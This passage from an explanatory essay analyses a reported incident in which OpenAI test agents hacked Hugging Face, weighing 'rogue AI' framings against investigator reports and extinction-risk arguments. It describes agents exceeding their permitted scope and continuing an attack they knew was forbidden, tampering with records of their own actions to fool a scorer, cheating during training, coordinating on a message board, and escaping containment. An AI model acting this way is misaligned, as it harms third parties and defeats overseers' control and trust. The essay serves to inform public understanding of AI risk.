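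Some coverage described the AI agent behind the hack as going rogue, as in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further and wrote of three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell in turn. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objections to Patel's language. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, thinks stories about superintelligent AI breaking free had long primed online commentators to react as they did.

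Others thought the agent had not gone rogue. Newport had argued in July that systems in this kind of test are designed to get round restrictions and hack into servers. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

Readers can check these descriptions against two reports published in August. One is by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote.

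The agents did not follow OpenAI's instructions. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told each agent to use one particular flaw in one target program, and warned that other approaches would fail. Agents often wrote that they were going beyond these instructions. One noted that it had permission to attack only the target. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." These statements contradict Woodward's description, as well as an early report in Fortune (2026) that the AI didn't know it was hacking, both of which came before the August reports.

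The test didn't reward the attack either. Agents had already found a shortcut that produced the right answers, and could have got a perfect score by handing them in. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and wrote that a scorer would also check how they had found each answer. Much of the attack was a search for ways to fool such a scorer, though as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using one.

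Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons a hundred agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
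| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents that sought equipment or login details fit the claim that resources help with most goals. But the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They did much of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it studied.

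OpenAI's account of training gives more support to the idea that the agents did what earned rewards. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training that produced the models in the July incident. This is good evidence that training can strengthen behaviour nobody intended, and OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

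The agents' behaviour was also goal-directed in the sense that the argument needs, because they looked for another route to a result when the permitted one was closed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

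The comparison with a film villain fits much less well. The agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but mainly to fool the automatic scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from humans. Neither report describes an agent that set out to hurt people. Some agents ended their own runs early to find something out for the others. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Unlike HAL, this agent gave up its run once it had little chance of finishing its job. That fits the calculation about shutdown, in which an agent has reason to stay on only if doing so helps achieve its goal.

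Calling the agents a "civilisation" at least conveys how much they cooperated. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* objects that they weren't loyal to each other and were only serving the goal they had been given. But an agent that gives up its own task to help others isn't straightforwardly serving that goal. OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained models to work together using an official tool, and that they kept doing so when they didn't have the tool. Training could therefore have produced behaviour that looks like loyalty without any feeling of loyalty.

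Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, uses "rogue" in a way that fits the evidence. He told Scientific American that the word is accurate if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals. He also said that hacking another company was never an acceptable way to complete the task.

It is harder to say how far these tendencies would carry over to other situations. The agents worked separately on many different tasks, but they were all taking the same kind of test, and those that joined the attack could read the same message board. OpenAI says that in early results from a similar test after the incident, agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems when given the standard instructions and software its customers use. If that result holds up, the agents did have a tendency to break into systems,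 but it depended heavily on the setting.

### Were people to blame?

The Los Angeles Times concludes that we should worry about humans, not machines. It says that AI systems are still under their handlers' control, and that OpenAI disabled safeguards that would have prevented the hack in order to see what would happen. OpenAI did switch off some safeguards, and agrees that its usual ones would have flagged the agents' actions. But it did so to measure what the models could do, and the other controls it relied on to keep them inside the test failed. OpenAI had found signs of trouble in late June and early July, when agents in earlier tests broke into one of its internal systems, and it resumed testing on 7 July after making fixes. It didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, so it is hard to see how they were under its control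 during it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. Seth told Fortune that phrases like "going rogue" make AI harder to control. They are right that OpenAI built the agents, chose the test and failed to contain them. It is less certain that the phrase misleads the public about this, since students in Petersen and Almor's study blamed the company more than the AI in both versions of the story.

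Blaming OpenAI doesn't make the agents any less dangerous. When a badly built dam bursts, people downstream are in danger even though the engineers are to blame. Researchers who warn of extinction also expect human mistakes. They think companies will keep building more capable systems without learning how to contain them. An incident in which a company failed to contain its agents supports that part of their argument, even if every failure was a person's fault.

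### Right for the wrong reason

Maria, the receptionist who heard an extinction warning on the radio, imagined a chatbot that resented its work. If the researchers are right about goals and resources, she has good reason to worry, but resentment isn't it. Seeing AI as a person could lead her to watch for the wrong signs. It could make her too frightened, or too calm because her chatbot is friendly or because an agent has asked itself whether a plan is ethical. Several agents did ask this in July, and nearly all of them carried on anyway. Mint suggests this surprises us only because we think of agents as people and expect them to have a conscience.

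The researchers' argument for extinction risk never depended on a machine that hates us, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face don't seem to have hated anyone. Her brother is right that language models predict text and that Skynet exists only in films, but his conclusion that there is nothing to worry about doesn't follow.

The argument does not depend on AI being malicious, but that is not enough reason to accept it. Training may not produce goals that last from one situation to the next. People may catch systems that try to gather resources, or killing everyone may be too difficult. Someone who doubts the warnings for these reasons has understood the argument and may be right. The July incident is useful evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but it is very little evidence about whether a far more capable system could overcome everyone who tried to stop it.
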